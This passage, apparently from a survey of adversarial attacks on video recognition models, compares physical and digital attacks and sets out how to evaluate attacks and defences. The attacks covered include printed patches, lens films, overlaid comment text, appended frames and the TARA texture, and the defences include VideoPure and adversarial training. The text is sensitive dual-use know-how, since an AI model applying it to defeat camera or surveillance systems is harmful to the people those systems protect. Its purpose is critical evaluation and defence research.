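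The method works when the attacker knows the distortion. Plinskiy and colleagues tested attacks on stored videos with several kinds of processing and computed the gradients through it where possible. The table gives success rates averaged over the models in their benchmark. The last column is for an attack by Korhonen and colleagues.

| Processing | Iterated gradient-sign | With momentum | Korhonen and colleagues |
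|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.5% | 87.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 92.5% | 86.0% | 49.1% |
| Cropping and resizing | 87.5% | 78.1% | 24.5% |
| Rotation | 79.4% | 67.5% | 16.8% |
| Median of neighbouring frames | 94.6% | 93.1% | 87.8% |

The iterated attack lost less than one percentage point to blur and about 14 to rotation. The attack by Korhonen and colleagues lost much more under the same processing. The paper doesn't report the individual results with and without knowledge of the processing, so we can't separate the benefit of that knowledge from other differences between the attacks. The contrast still shows that how well a perturbation survives blur or rotation depends on the attack that produced it.

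Tests on a newer kind of model gave similar results. *Protecting Your Video Content* (2025) describes perturbations that stop Video-LLaMA, a language model that takes video, from describing videos correctly. The perturbations still worked after the researchers shrank each frame from 224 × 224 to 112 × 112 pixels, and after they smoothed the frames with an averaging filter, but in both tests they had included the processing when optimising the perturbations. They also converted videos between file formats, but they used FFV1, a codec that preserves every pixel value, so that test doesn't show whether the perturbations survive ordinary compression.

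An attack can fail even when the attacker knows how the video will be distorted. Cakiroglu and colleagues tried to make the detector Tau-Anchor flag real videos as generated, accounting for the conversion to 360 pixels when they computed the attack. The attack caused no false flags beyond those caused by the conversion alone.

A perturbation usually has to be larger to be robust. In the eight-pixel example, suppose the pattern may land zero to three pixels to the right. At each pixel, a positive change raises the loss for two of these four positions and a negative change raises it for the other two, so the average gradient is zero and no faint pattern of that kind can help the attacker. Coarser patterns still have some effect after a small shift, but they make less use of the gradient, so the attacker must change pixels by more grey levels to raise the loss by the same amount.

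Huang and colleagues found a related trade-off under a fixed limit. They trained one version of their perturbation to survive two-frame averaging, without requiring its frames to resemble each other. It reduced the PSNR to 6.47 decibels before filtering, but the PSNR rose to between 18.50 and 21.35 decibels under the three filters it had not been trained for. Training on one distortion therefore gave only partial protection against similar ones. Requiring the frames to resemble each other made the perturbation weaker on unfiltered videos, at 12.17 decibels, but much stronger on filtered ones.

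A physical attacker has to simulate the whole chain of distortions without knowing the camera's settings, the codec or how the software samples frames. Even if the simulation is accurate, a lamp can't remove existing light or reach the far side of the street.

### A film over the lens

A translucent film on the lens avoids some of these problems. All the light that forms the picture passes through it, so the film can affect the sky and distant objects as well as nearby surfaces. It can also darken parts of the picture, which a lamp cannot, and it moves with the camera. In *Adversarial Camera Stickers* (2019), Juncheng Li, Frank Schmidt and Zico Kolter showed that a translucent sticker with small dots could make an image classifier mistake one kind of object for another.

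But the film is much too close to the lens to be in focus. Light from each point in the scene spreads over a wide area of the film before the lens brings it together, so a small dot on the film appears in the picture as a large, faint smudge. The film can therefore produce only a few broad patches of colour, whereas most whole-frame attacks need to change neighbouring pixels separately. The blur would remove nearly all the detail from the repeated frame that Li and colleagues proposed putting on a transparent foil.

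The pattern also stays the same from frame to frame, so it needs no synchronisation but can't imitate motion. It would survive all seven filters that Huang and colleagues tested. It still darkens a pale wall by more grey levels than it does a black coat, and automatic exposure would correct for any overall dimming.

An attacker who can reach the camera to attach the film could cover the lens instead. As when the attacker has access to the feed, a perturbation is worth the trouble only if someone is watching the footage.

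## Printed patches, overlaid text and added frames

An attacker who accepts that people may see the pattern can avoid many of these losses. A patch changes only one region of the picture but can change the pixels there by any amount. Chen and colleagues argue in their study of bullet-screen comments that this freedom makes patches stronger than whole-frame perturbations in the physical world.

Much of a printed patch's advantage over a small perturbation comes from its higher contrast. Suppose a camera and its software halve every difference in brightness. A perturbation of 4 grey levels shrinks to 2, whereas two areas of a print that differ by 150 grey levels still differ by 75. These areas can also be several pixels wide, so moving the print by one pixel changes only their edges.

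A printed patch covers the surface beneath it, so the attacker doesn't have to account for that surface's color. It can make a region darker or brighter, while a lamp can only make it brighter, and it moves with the object it is attached to. It also doesn't have to be aligned in time with the video, because the pattern is the same in every frame.

The drawback is that a patch covers only a small part of each frame. In the earlier straight-line example, changing all 602,112 values of a C3D clip by 10 grey levels raised the loss by 6. A patch over 2 per cent of each frame covers about 12,000 values, and it would have to change each of them by 500 grey levels, about twice the full range, to raise the loss by the same amount. A patch therefore has to contain features that the model responds to strongly enough to outweigh the rest of the scene, because it can't rely on adding up small changes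 across the whole picture.

### Text scrolling over a video

Some video platforms scroll viewers' comments, called bullet-screen comments, across the picture as it plays. Chen and colleagues disguised their patches as these comments. For each video, a captioning program describes the first frame. The attack then lays four copies of this description over the video and moves them one pixel to the left in each frame.

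A small neural network sets where each copy of the text starts and how transparent it is. The network learns by querying the victim model, and its reward rises as the probability of the correct label falls. The most transparent text allowed is half-transparent, which still changes pixels by far more than the limits used in whole-frame attacks. White text at that setting turns a pixel value of 100 into 177.

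The table gives the success rates. I3D-Slow is the slow branch of SlowFast on its own.

| Model and dataset | White square | Comments, random search | Comments, learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 73.3% | 68.8% | 90.1% |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | 97.4% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| I3D-Slow, UCF-101 | 92.1% | 89.6% | 96.5% |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 92.2% | 83.3% | 91.2% |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 96.9% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
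| I3D-Slow, HMDB-51 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

The comments from the learned search covered 4.8 to 7.5 per cent of the picture on average. Their success rate was still 67.9 to 93.9 per cent against a defence that smooths areas of sharp contrast.

The random search does surprisingly well, but its figures don't measure how often an ordinary comment would change a label. Chen and colleagues gave it as many tries as the learned search had used, an average of about 950 to 4,300 per video.

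This text exists only in the video file. To reproduce it in front of a camera, an attacker would have to hang half-transparent text between the lens and the scene and slide it sideways at a fixed speed. They would also first have to test thousands of positions on the same footage. The experiments show that changing a small part of the picture can be enough to fool a model, but they don't test whether patches work better in the physical world.

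### Other visible edits to a file

*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents STDE, an attack on models that return only a label. STDE covers parts of selected frames with rectangles cut from another video. The first rectangles are large enough to change the label. The attack then varies their position, their size and the choice of frames, keeping versions that cover less of the video while the label stays wrong. Jing and colleagues later compared STDE with DBA.

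STDE succeeded on 100 per cent of videos with C3D, the non-local network and TPN. Because the search starts from a video that the model already misclassifies, the area covered at the end is more informative than the success rate. Untargeted attacks covered 0.7 to 6.1 per cent of the video and took about 1,800 to 2,800 queries. Targeted attacks, which used rectangles from a video of the target class, covered 7.0 to 26.1 per cent. If a quarter of the picture shows billiards, a model that outputs "billiards" may simply be recognising the inserted video.

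The same researchers reran the comment attack on C3D and UCF-101, with access to the model's probabilities and a limit of 10,000 queries. The attack succeeded on 70.9 per cent of videos, compared with 90.1 per cent in the original study. The two tests used different videos, but the gap suggests that the original figure depends on the experimental setup.

An attacker can also add new frames and leave the original ones unchanged. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) added two closing frames with the words "thanks for watching", then used the model's parameters to compute a small perturbation for those frames alone. In one example, the model still labelled the video "bench press" when the plain closing frames were added, but labelled it "surfing" when those frames were perturbed.

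Attacks computed for single videos succeeded on 95.1 to 100 per cent of UCF-101 videos across six models. A universal perturbation of the closing frames succeeded on 98.4 per cent of videos against the convolutional model P3D, compared with 20.7 per cent for one added to the original frames. Perturbations transferred between models much less reliably. When computed on five models and tested on the sixth, they succeeded on 2.0 to 77.6 per cent of videos.

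Both attacks require the attacker to control the video file. STDE's rectangles show moving footage and disappear between frames, which a pasted object can't do. The closing frames work only if the model receives them in the same clip as the action, as it did in these tests. If a system averages its scores over ten clips, the closing frames might appear only in the last one, and a live feed has no closing frames.

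### Patches that follow a moving person

A pattern in front of a camera has to stay on something in the scene. In *A motional but temporally consistent physical video examples*, Du, Wei and colleagues (2022) designed patches to attack human action recognition models. The patches follow the movement in the video but keep the same appearance.

The method first tracks an object through the video to find the region the patch may occupy in each frame. The centres of these regions form a map of the patch's movement. A step called gradient sharing then makes the pattern consistent across frames. In general, when one pattern appears throughout a clip, its gradient is the sum of the gradients from every frame, each mapped back to the pattern's coordinates. A change that helps in one frame and hurts in the others therefore largely cancels out.

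Du and colleagues report a success rate of 77.5 per cent against a real-time action recognition system. In their abstract, they don't name the model, give the number of trials or describe the filming conditions. The precision of the success rate depends on the number of trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 62 to 88 per cent for 31 successes in 40 independent trials, and about 71 to 83 per cent for 155 successes in 200.

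They also claim to be the first to attack such models in the physical world. That could hold only for patches, because the coloured-bulb demonstration in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* came out earlier. Nguyen and colleagues overlooked Du and colleagues' patches in their survey, although the patches were published eight months before it.

### One texture for many camera paths

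*Across Viewpoints and Time*, a preprint from October 2026, tests a printed pattern against much newer models. Its attack, TARA, computes one circular texture for each model, which has to work on unseen videos. The attacker knows the model's parameters and attaches the texture to a surface, but can't control how the object or the camera moves afterwards.

To train the texture, the researchers needed to know how a fixed surface looks from frame to frame. They recorded this for 605 clips from EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a collection of first-person kitchen videos, and 328 from Something-Something V2. In each clip, an annotator chose a roughly flat surface. Software then tracked points on it and, for each frame, estimated a homography, a formula that gives the position, size and slant of a flat pattern in the picture. Other programs marked hands and arms that passed in front, and people checked the results.

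With this information, the researchers can draw any texture into a video as if it had been there during filming:

$$\tilde{x}_t = (1 - M_t)\odot x_t + M_t \odot W_{H_t}(\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the texture, $W_{H_t}$ applies the homography for frame $t$, and $M_t$ is 1 where the texture is visible and 0 elsewhere. The texture replaces the pixels it covers instead of adding to them. It stays the same throughout the clip, and only the camera's view of it changes.

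A single texture is hard to compute because a change that helps on one video may hinder on another. TARA's first stage therefore ignores the action labels. It makes the model's internal representations of the attacked clips resemble one another more than they resemble the clean versions, by minimising:

$$\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} \ln\Big(1+\exp\frac{s(z_i^a, z_i^c)-s(z_i^a, z_j^a)}{\tau}\Big)$$

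$B$ is the number of clips in a batch, $z_i^a$ and $z_i^c$ are the representations of clip $i$ with and without the texture, $s$ is the cosine between two representations, and $\tau$ is 0.1. If an attacked clip has a cosine of 0.9 with its clean version and 0.3 with another attacked clip, the term for that pair is about 6. If the cosines are 0.4 and 0.8, the term is about 0.02.

The second stage uses gradient-sign steps to lower the probability of the correct label. It gives more weight to clips where less of the texture is visible, so a clip with a quarter of the median visible area counts twice as much as the median clip. The loss uses the model's final prediction, which combines all its views of the video. For recognition with V-JEPA 2, the views are three crops from each of two segments.

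### Results with the texture drawn into videos

Besides recognition, the researchers tested anticipation, in which the model predicts an action that hasn't started yet. The table gives success rates on validation clips that the attacker hadn't used. EOT is a patch trained with expectation over transformation. EOT, BTC-UAP and TARA all used the same recorded paths for training.

| Task and model | Black circle | Random pattern | BTC-UAP | EOT | TARA |
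|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation, V-JEPA 2 | 3.3% | 4.7% | 10.4% | 25.1% | 26.1% |
| Anticipation, V-JEPA 2.1 | 5.0% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 57.1% | 67.1% |
| Anticipation, AVT | 5.0% | 6.1% | 28.3% | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| Recognition, V-JEPA 2 | 5.6% | 4.9% | 5.6% | 30.6% | 34.7% |
| Recognition, VideoMAE | 10.8% | 1.8% | 17.7% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| Recognition, InternVideo2 | 2.9% | 0.3% | 15.7% | 13.2% | 25.7% |

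V-JEPA 2.1 (2026) is a successor to V-JEPA 2, AVT (2021) is a transformer that predicts future actions, and InternVideo2 (2024) is a video encoder.

The two controls, a black circle and a random pattern covering the same surface, caused far fewer errors on most models, which shows that the computed pattern matters. On VideoMAE, however, TARA beat the black circle by only 7 points and did no better than BTC-UAP.

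TARA's lead over EOT also varies. For anticipation with V-JEPA 2, it is one percentage point, which is at most two or three clips. With other random seeds, TARA's success rate on that task ranged from 24.6 to 26.1 per cent, so the lead could be due to chance. The lead was much larger on V-JEPA 2.1 and InternVideo2.

As a fixed texture, BTC-UAP had an average success rate of 17.4 per cent on anticipation and 13.0 per cent on recognition. The original version by Kim and colleagues relies on changes from frame to frame, which a fixed texture can't reproduce. Kim and colleagues reported much higher digital success rates, but they tested other models and tasks, so the difference doesn't measure how much less effective the attack is as a texture.

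### Learning how the surface moves

Training on the recorded paths had the largest effect. When the researchers trained the texture fixed in the centre of the picture and then tested it along real paths, average success on anticipation fell from 41.1 to 6.6 per cent, barely above the 5.4 per cent for a random pattern. It fell from 67.1 to 5.7 per cent on V-JEPA 2.1 and from 26.1 to 10.9 per cent on V-JEPA 2.

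Removing either stage of the method made much less difference. Average success was 36.4 per cent without the first stage and 39.2 per cent without the second. Most of the attack's strength therefore comes from knowing roughly how surfaces move through a picture, information that any patch attack could use in training.

Another test on V-JEPA 2 separated the effect of new videos from that of new paths. It used 74 clips for each combination of familiar or unfamiliar footage with a familiar or unfamiliar path.

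| Footage and path | Trained at the centre | EOT | TARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known footage, known path | 17.6% | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| Known footage, new path | 17.6% | 24.3% | 31.5% |
| New footage, known path | 13.5% | 32.4% | 43.2% |
| New footage, new path | 9.5% | 16.2% | 28.8% |

TARA's results changed little on new footage when the camera path was familiar, but fell by 9 to 14 points when the path was new. An attacker who can't predict how a camera will move past an object should therefore expect results closer to those in the last row.

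A patch can also affect parts of the picture that it doesn't cover. In an attack on DiLA, a model that generates future frames, the patch had a texture designed to increase errors outside it. On validation clips, this patch lowered the PSNR of the generated frames from 17.19 to 12.66 decibels. A black patch lowered it only to 16.51, so covering part of the picture doesn't explain most of the damage.

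### Printing the texture and filming it

For the physical test, the researchers printed textures at a fixed size, attached them to roughly flat surfaces and filmed people performing actions. They collected 348 clips totaling 8,645 frames. These include clean recordings and recordings with a plain white patch in the same place, which they used to recover the surface's position. Separate viewers confirmed that people could still understand the actions.

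The table compares two kinds of result for V-JEPA 2, the only model tested with filmed prints. For the first, the researchers digitally added the texture to their own recordings. For the second, they filmed the print.

| Task | Pattern | Drawn into the recording | Printed and filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | EOT | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Anticipation | TARA | 32.4% | 32.1% |
| Recognition | EOT | 21.2% | 23.1% |
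| Recognition | TARA | 25.8% | 28.2% |

Printing and filming caused almost no loss, and in two of the four rows the filmed print did slightly better than the digital version. This strongly supports the argument that a high-contrast pattern can survive being filmed, although the two columns come from different recordings and so aren't exactly comparable.

The digital figures may also be a little low. When the software couldn't locate the surface, the researchers left the frame unchanged, even if the surface was in view. They had a usable position for about 81 per cent of the sampled frames in the real-world set. A real print stays visible in some of the frames where the digital version is missing, which could offset part of the loss from printing and filming.

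Simulated distortions gave similar results. TARA's success rate stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed the brightness, added noise or applied JPEG compression. Strong blur reduced it, especially for anticipation, by removing fine detail from the texture. A patch tolerates more blur than a faint perturbation does, but TARA's still depends partly on small features.

The comparison between TARA and EOT is much less certain because the paper doesn't report how many clips each physical rate is based on. If both patterns were tested on the same number of clips, the percentages imply at least 28 clips per pattern for anticipation and 39 for recognition. At those minimums, TARA's lead would be one clip in anticipation and two in recognition. With larger samples the lead would be more clips, but the paper gives no confidence intervals for it.

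The physical test also lacks a control that the digital one has. The researchers compared each recording of a printed texture with a recording of a white patch under matching actions and conditions. Two takes of the same action are never identical, so the model's prediction might have changed in some cases without any attack. Filming the white patch twice, or filming a printed random pattern, would show how often this happens. An unknown part of the 32.1 and 28.2 per cent may therefore come from ordinary variation between takes.

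### Comparing the two physical studies

Du and colleagues' 77.5 per cent is more than twice TARA's best physical result, but the two attacks were tested on different tasks and under different conditions, so the higher rate doesn't mean a stronger attack. Du and colleagues' patches follow a moving person and target a system that recognises actions in real time. TARA uses one texture on flat surfaces, with camera paths the attacker doesn't choose, and its best physical result is for predicting future actions.

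The victim models may account for much of the difference. In TARA's digital anticipation tests, the same method succeeded on 26.1 per cent of clips with V-JEPA 2 and 67.1 per cent with V-JEPA 2.1. This 41-point gap between two closely related models is almost as large as the gap between the two physical studies. The distance to the camera, the size of the patch and the number of possible labels could also change the success rate.

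TARA provides more useful evidence about current models, because it identifies the model it attacks and compares digital and filmed versions of the same textures. But its physical results cover only one model, whose parameters the attacker knew. TARA reports no test of a texture on a model other than the one it was computed for, so its success rates don't apply to an attacker who doesn't know which model is in use.

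## Testing whether an attack works outside the digital setting

To find out whether an attack threatens a particular camera system, an evaluator should state where the attack enters the system, fix the budget, run controls, vary where the clip starts, film the attack, vary the filming conditions, count independent trials and test a defended model. Readers can check a published result in the same order, because they can tell from the paper which steps were skipped.

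### The point of entry and the budget

The evaluator first states whether the perturbation enters through the stored file, the feed or the scene, so that nobody quotes a digital success rate as a physical one. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) divides a physical attack into three stages: computing the perturbation digitally, producing it physically, and measuring the result with a scanner, camera or other sensor. Only the last stage produces a physical success rate. People who confuse the two rates usually base a real-world claim on results for Kinetics-400 or UCF-101 videos that nobody refilmed. For example, the survey caption presented a digital success rate of 93 per cent as the result for a coloured bulb.

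The evaluator then fixes the budget before computing anything. For an attack on a file or a feed, it is enough to state the budget in grey levels. For an attack on the scene, the budget should be a quantity another person could measure, such as the size of a print or the brightness of a lamp. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), for instance, gives the size of its road-sign patches in inches. The evaluator should also measure how much the attack changes the recorded pixels.

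Fixing the perturbation budget prevents a paper from reporting the faintness of one perturbation alongside the success rate of another. If an abstract describes a perturbation as "imperceptible" and reports a 93 per cent success rate, readers can check whether both claims come from the same row of the results.

### Controls for ordinary errors

A clean control shows how often the label changes without an attack. In a physical test, this means filming the same action twice. A random control uses a random pattern of the same strength as the attack. A non-optimised control replaces the attack pattern with something ordinary that takes up the same space or gives the same amount of light, such as a white patch or a lamp held at the attack's average brightness.

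Suppose the label changes in 8 per cent of clean pairs, 20 per cent of trials with a steady lamp, 45 per cent with random flicker and 60 per cent with the computed flicker. A paper without controls would report 60 per cent, but only 15 percentage points come from computing the pattern. The digital experiments in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* included random flicker, but the demonstration with a bulb did not.

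If any strong flicker causes errors in the random control, the system is unreliable under changing light. An attacker could exploit this without knowing anything about the model, so the operator would gain little protection from keeping its parameters secret.

### Clip starts and filming conditions

For a perturbation that changes over time, the evaluator should test every possible clip start, or a random sample if the clips are long, and report both the average and the lowest success rate. This step may be missing from a paper if the perturbation has exactly as many frames as the model's clip and the paper never discusses alignment. A single aligned test would not have revealed that the lipstick perturbation failed at twelve of sixteen offsets. On a live feed, the evaluator should also report how long the attack suppresses the correct label.

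The next step is to film the attack and give the recording to the same model. The digital and filmed versions should use the same pattern and similar scenes, so that the difference between their results measures how much filming weakens the attack. Some papers call an attack physically realisable after testing it only with simulated blur and rotation.

The evaluator then changes the viewpoint, distance, lighting and camera, first one at a time and then in combination. Some of these conditions should be new to the attacker, because a pattern may work only in the conditions used to compute it. TARA's texture, for example, did worse on unfamiliar camera paths. A test in one room, with one camera at one distance, can show that an attack is possible there, but the success rate may not apply elsewhere.

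### How well simulations predict physical success

Filming many patches is expensive, so researchers have tried to make simulations more realistic. *REAP* is a benchmark of 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. Its software draws a patch onto each sign, matching the sign's angle and lighting. To check the rendering, the researchers photographed 44 signs with and without a real patch and compared the photographs with the simulated versions.

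They then compared this benchmark with a simpler, common test, which pastes an artificial sign onto a random background. The attacker knew the detector's parameters and computed one patch for each type of sign. The table gives the share of detected signs that the patch made the detector miss or misclassify. DINO here is an object detector, unrelated to the encoder DINOv2.

| Detector | 10 × 10 inch patch, simple test | Same patch, realistic test | Two 10 × 20 inch patches, simple test | Same patches, realistic test |
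|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The simple test overstated attack success in every case, by 13 to 50 points, and failed to predict which types of sign were easiest to attack. Lighting explained more of the gap than geometry did. When Hingun and colleagues stopped matching the patch to the light in each photograph, attack success rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

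*REAP* adds its patches to images digitally, so the 39.2 per cent figure is not a physical success rate either. Its detectors also process single photographs, so the benchmark doesn't cover timing.

Later studies have compared digital patterns with real prints, with mixed results. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches added digitally lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed patches lowered it only to 0.90, less than a quarter of the digital effect. The paper attributes the difference to the printer, which changed the colour of more than 99 per cent of the pixels, and to noise, which changed the recorded values from moment to moment.

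*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) compares attacks on still images before and after printing and scanning. The models' accuracy under APGD, a white-box attack, rose by only 4 points afterward. Under Square Attack, which queries the model without knowing its parameters, it rose by 39.6 points. APGD's small loss of effectiveness shows that a faint perturbation can survive printing and scanning, but a scanner holds the page flat and lights it evenly, and the page contains the whole image, as in the early experiments with printed photographs.

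Other attacks lost little effectiveness even outside a scanner. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches remained effective after printing, filming and placement in real scenes, and TARA's filmed prints did about as well as its digital versions. Because the loss depends on the attack, an evaluator has to test each attack physically and can't estimate its success rate by applying a fixed reduction to the digital one.

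### Counting independent trials

A demonstration that omits the number of attempts gives no success rate, since three convincing videos could come from three attempts or three hundred. The usual signs of this problem are links to example videos, or the phrase "successfully fooled the model," with no count of attempts. The evaluator should decide the number of trials in advance and report the result of every one.

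Even with a count, the true rate remains uncertain. For a success rate of $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, the Wilson interval is:

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

For a 95 per cent interval, $z$ is 1.96. In a hypothetical test with 31 successes in 40 trials, $\hat p$ is 0.775 and the interval runs from about 62 to 88 per cent.

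The formula assumes that each trial provides new information, which is not true of repeated takes in one place. Suppose the 40 trials came from four scenes, with ten takes in each, and the attack succeeded 10, 10, 9 and 2 times. It nearly always works in three scenes and usually fails in the fourth, so the outcome depends mostly on the scene. A standard correction divides the number of trials by:

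$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of takes per scene and $\rho$ is the correlation between takes in the same scene. For these four scenes $\rho$ is about 0.67, so the 40 trials give about as much information as six independent ones. The table shows how the interval widens as the correlation increases.

| Correlation within a scene | Equivalent independent trials | 95% interval for a rate of 77.5% |
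|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 62% to 88% |
| 0.2 | 14.3 | 52% to 92% |
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 42% to 94% |
| 0.67 | 5.7 | 38% to 95% |

Filming more takes in the same scenes would add little information. At a correlation of 0.67, a thousand takes spread over four scenes give about as much information as six independent trials, so filming in new scenes is more useful. Four scenes are also too few to estimate the correlation well, so even the widest interval here is approximate. Counting video frames as trials overstates the sample size even more, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

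Reports of failed attacks also need to state the number of trials. If an attack never succeeds in 20 independent trials, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its success rate still extends to 16 per cent, so the test doesn't show that the system is safe. Hingun and colleagues point out that physical patch tests usually use too few images to support statistical conclusions, and that angles, distances, lighting and even printers vary between papers.

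### Removing perturbations with a diffusion model

An attack that works on an unprotected model may fail against a deployed system that cleans its input first. Testing a defence only against attackers who don't know about it can also make it look stronger than it is. An evaluator should therefore test both an unaware attacker, who knows the model but not the defence, and an adaptive attacker, who knows both and computes the perturbation against the model and defence together.

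*VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence based on a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to produce video by removing noise in small steps. The defence first compresses the video into a smaller representation and adds noise in six steps to cover the perturbation. The diffusion model predicts this noise from the video, and the defence adds the noise predicted for the first frame to every frame. This preserves more of the scene than random noise would.

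The model then removes the noise in six steps, each of which produces an estimate of the clean video. The final result is a seventh estimate. The defence pushes every estimate away from the original input, which may contain the perturbation, while keeping neighbouring frames consistent with the motion in the video. The classifier labels all seven estimates, and the defence outputs the most common label. This takes about 8.5 seconds per video on one graphics card, which is too slow for a live feed that needs a new label every second.

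The researchers tested the defence on 101 UCF-101 videos and 100 Kinetics-400 videos, all of which the undefended models classified correctly. The attacks in the table could change each value by 4 grey levels. An adaptive attacker can estimate gradients through a defence using BPDA, which treats the defence as if it left the video unchanged, or DiffAttack, which calculates the gradient through the diffusion steps in segments. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the six attacks in the main comparison.

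| Model and dataset | No attack | Unaware attacker | Adaptive, BPDA | Adaptive, DiffAttack | Lowest of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local, UCF-101 | 96% | 94.1% | 100% | 89.1% | 55.4% |
| SlowFast, UCF-101 | 98% | 75.2% | 90.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Non-local, Kinetics-400 | 91% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 81.0% | 61.0% |
| SlowFast, Kinetics-400 | 93% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 71.0% | 66.0% |

*VideoPure* averages these results over the six attacks, which gives 78.9 to 85.9 per cent. The last column is more relevant, because an attacker would choose the most effective attack. In three of the four rows, that attack was temporal translation by an attacker who did not know about the defence.

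In all four rows of the table, the adaptive attack, BPDA, did less damage than the same kind of attack by someone unaware of the defence. For the non-local network on UCF-101, accuracy was even higher under BPDA than with no attack. With the limit raised to 16 grey levels, that network's accuracy fell to 73.3 per cent under the unaware attack but stayed at 100 per cent under BPDA. An adaptive attacker could do at least as well by reusing the unaware attacker's perturbation, so these results show that BPDA's gradient estimates were poor.

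Jiang and colleagues adjusted the seven estimates partly to make gradients hard to follow. Without that adjustment, accuracy under BPDA was 69.3 per cent instead of 100. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) warns that defences of this kind are particularly vulnerable once an attacker computes the gradients accurately.

The researchers also ran AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on only 30 videos because one of its components took 10.3 hours per video. The model classified 73.3 per cent of the videos correctly with *VideoPure* and 26.7 per cent with DiffPure, an earlier diffusion defence. The Wilson intervals are about 56 to 86 per cent and 14 to 44 per cent, so *VideoPure*'s lead in this test is unlikely to be due to chance. However, this test also used BPDA, so it has the same weakness.

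Simpler defences fared much worse against adaptive attackers. With frame shuffling, the non-local network's accuracy on UCF-101 fell from 84.1 per cent against an unaware attacker to 12.9 per cent against an adaptive one. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found a similar drop on images of web pages. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0 per cent (interval 28.3 to 51.7) against unaware attackers and 8.3 per cent (interval 1.7 to 16.7) against adaptive ones. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

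An adaptive attack must also be designed for the defence under test. *Keep It Real* (2025) criticises a study that tested an improved image defence only with the attack that had broken the previous version. *FMVP* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a video defence that replaces randomly chosen parts of the video with noise and trains a network to fill them in. The paper reports accuracy above 87 per cent under the iterated gradient attack on UCF-101 and HMDB-51. It also reports that the defence did better than earlier ones against an adaptive attack called DiffHammer. Two of the defence's three versions learn from examples of one known attack, so a reader needs to know which version a success rate belongs to and whether the test used the same attack as the training.

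### Training on perturbed videos

Adversarial training changes the model instead of its input. At each training step, the developer computes a perturbation that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the perturbed video correctly. An ordinary white-box attack on the trained model is already adaptive because the defence is in the weights.

This protection can lower accuracy on ordinary videos. Kinfu and Vidal trained their UCF-101 network in several ways, and the table shows its accuracy under the iterated gradient-sign attack.

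| Defence | No attack | 4 grey levels | 8 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Training with a limit of 8 grey levels | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 10.6% |
| Training with a limit rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 17.2% |
| Separate network that removes perturbations | 81.6% | 69.7% | 59.8% | 54.1% |

The figures in the last row aren't comparable with those for adversarial training, although they look best, because the attacker in that row is unaware of the defence. Kinfu and Vidal note that the attack doesn't target the separate network.

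They also found that the attack worked best with a step size of about 1 grey level for a perturbation limit of 4, and 1.8 for a limit of 8. Smaller and larger steps both weakened the attack, so a badly chosen step can make any defence look stronger than it is.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues made adversarial training faster by computing each perturbation in one step, and tested it on a transformer as well. Video Swin trained this way classified 61.7 per cent of UCF-101 videos correctly without an attack and 46.2 per cent under AutoAttack with a limit of 10 grey levels. With ordinary training, it classified 59.9 and 3.3 per cent correctly. The protection did not reduce accuracy on clean videos in this test, although both models were much less accurate than Kinfu and Vidal's undefended network.

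Some figures in the same study are suspect because they show higher accuracy under attack than on clean videos. A convolutional model trained with one earlier method had 15.7 per cent accuracy on clean HMDB-51 videos but 26.4 per cent under the iterated attack. An attack should not raise accuracy, so either the attack was faulty or the two measurements differed in some other way. The AutoAttack results don't have this problem, so they are more credible.

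Hingun and colleagues tested adversarial training against patches more carefully. On Faster R-CNN, it reduced the smallest patch's success rate in the realistic test from 39.2 to 5.1 per cent. This surprised them, so they looked for stronger attacks, and computing a separate patch for each sign raised the rate to 16.0 per cent. They conclude only tentatively that the defence works.

### Four studies compared

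The table shows the procedure applied to the digital one-frame attack by Hwang and colleagues, the stream attack by Li and colleagues, and two physical studies, one using a coloured bulb (Pony, Naeh and Mannor) and the other a printed texture (TARA).

| Step | One-frame attack (digital) | Li and colleagues (stream) | Coloured bulb (physical) | TARA (physical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point of entry | Stored file | Video feed | Light in the scene | Print on a surface |
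| Budget | 2 to 16 grey levels in one frame | 10 grey levels | Not given for the filmed pattern | Fixed print size, any contrast |
| Controls | Random noise, used only to find the weakest frame | Clips without a perturbation | Random flicker, in digital tests only | Random pattern in digital tests, white patch when filmed |
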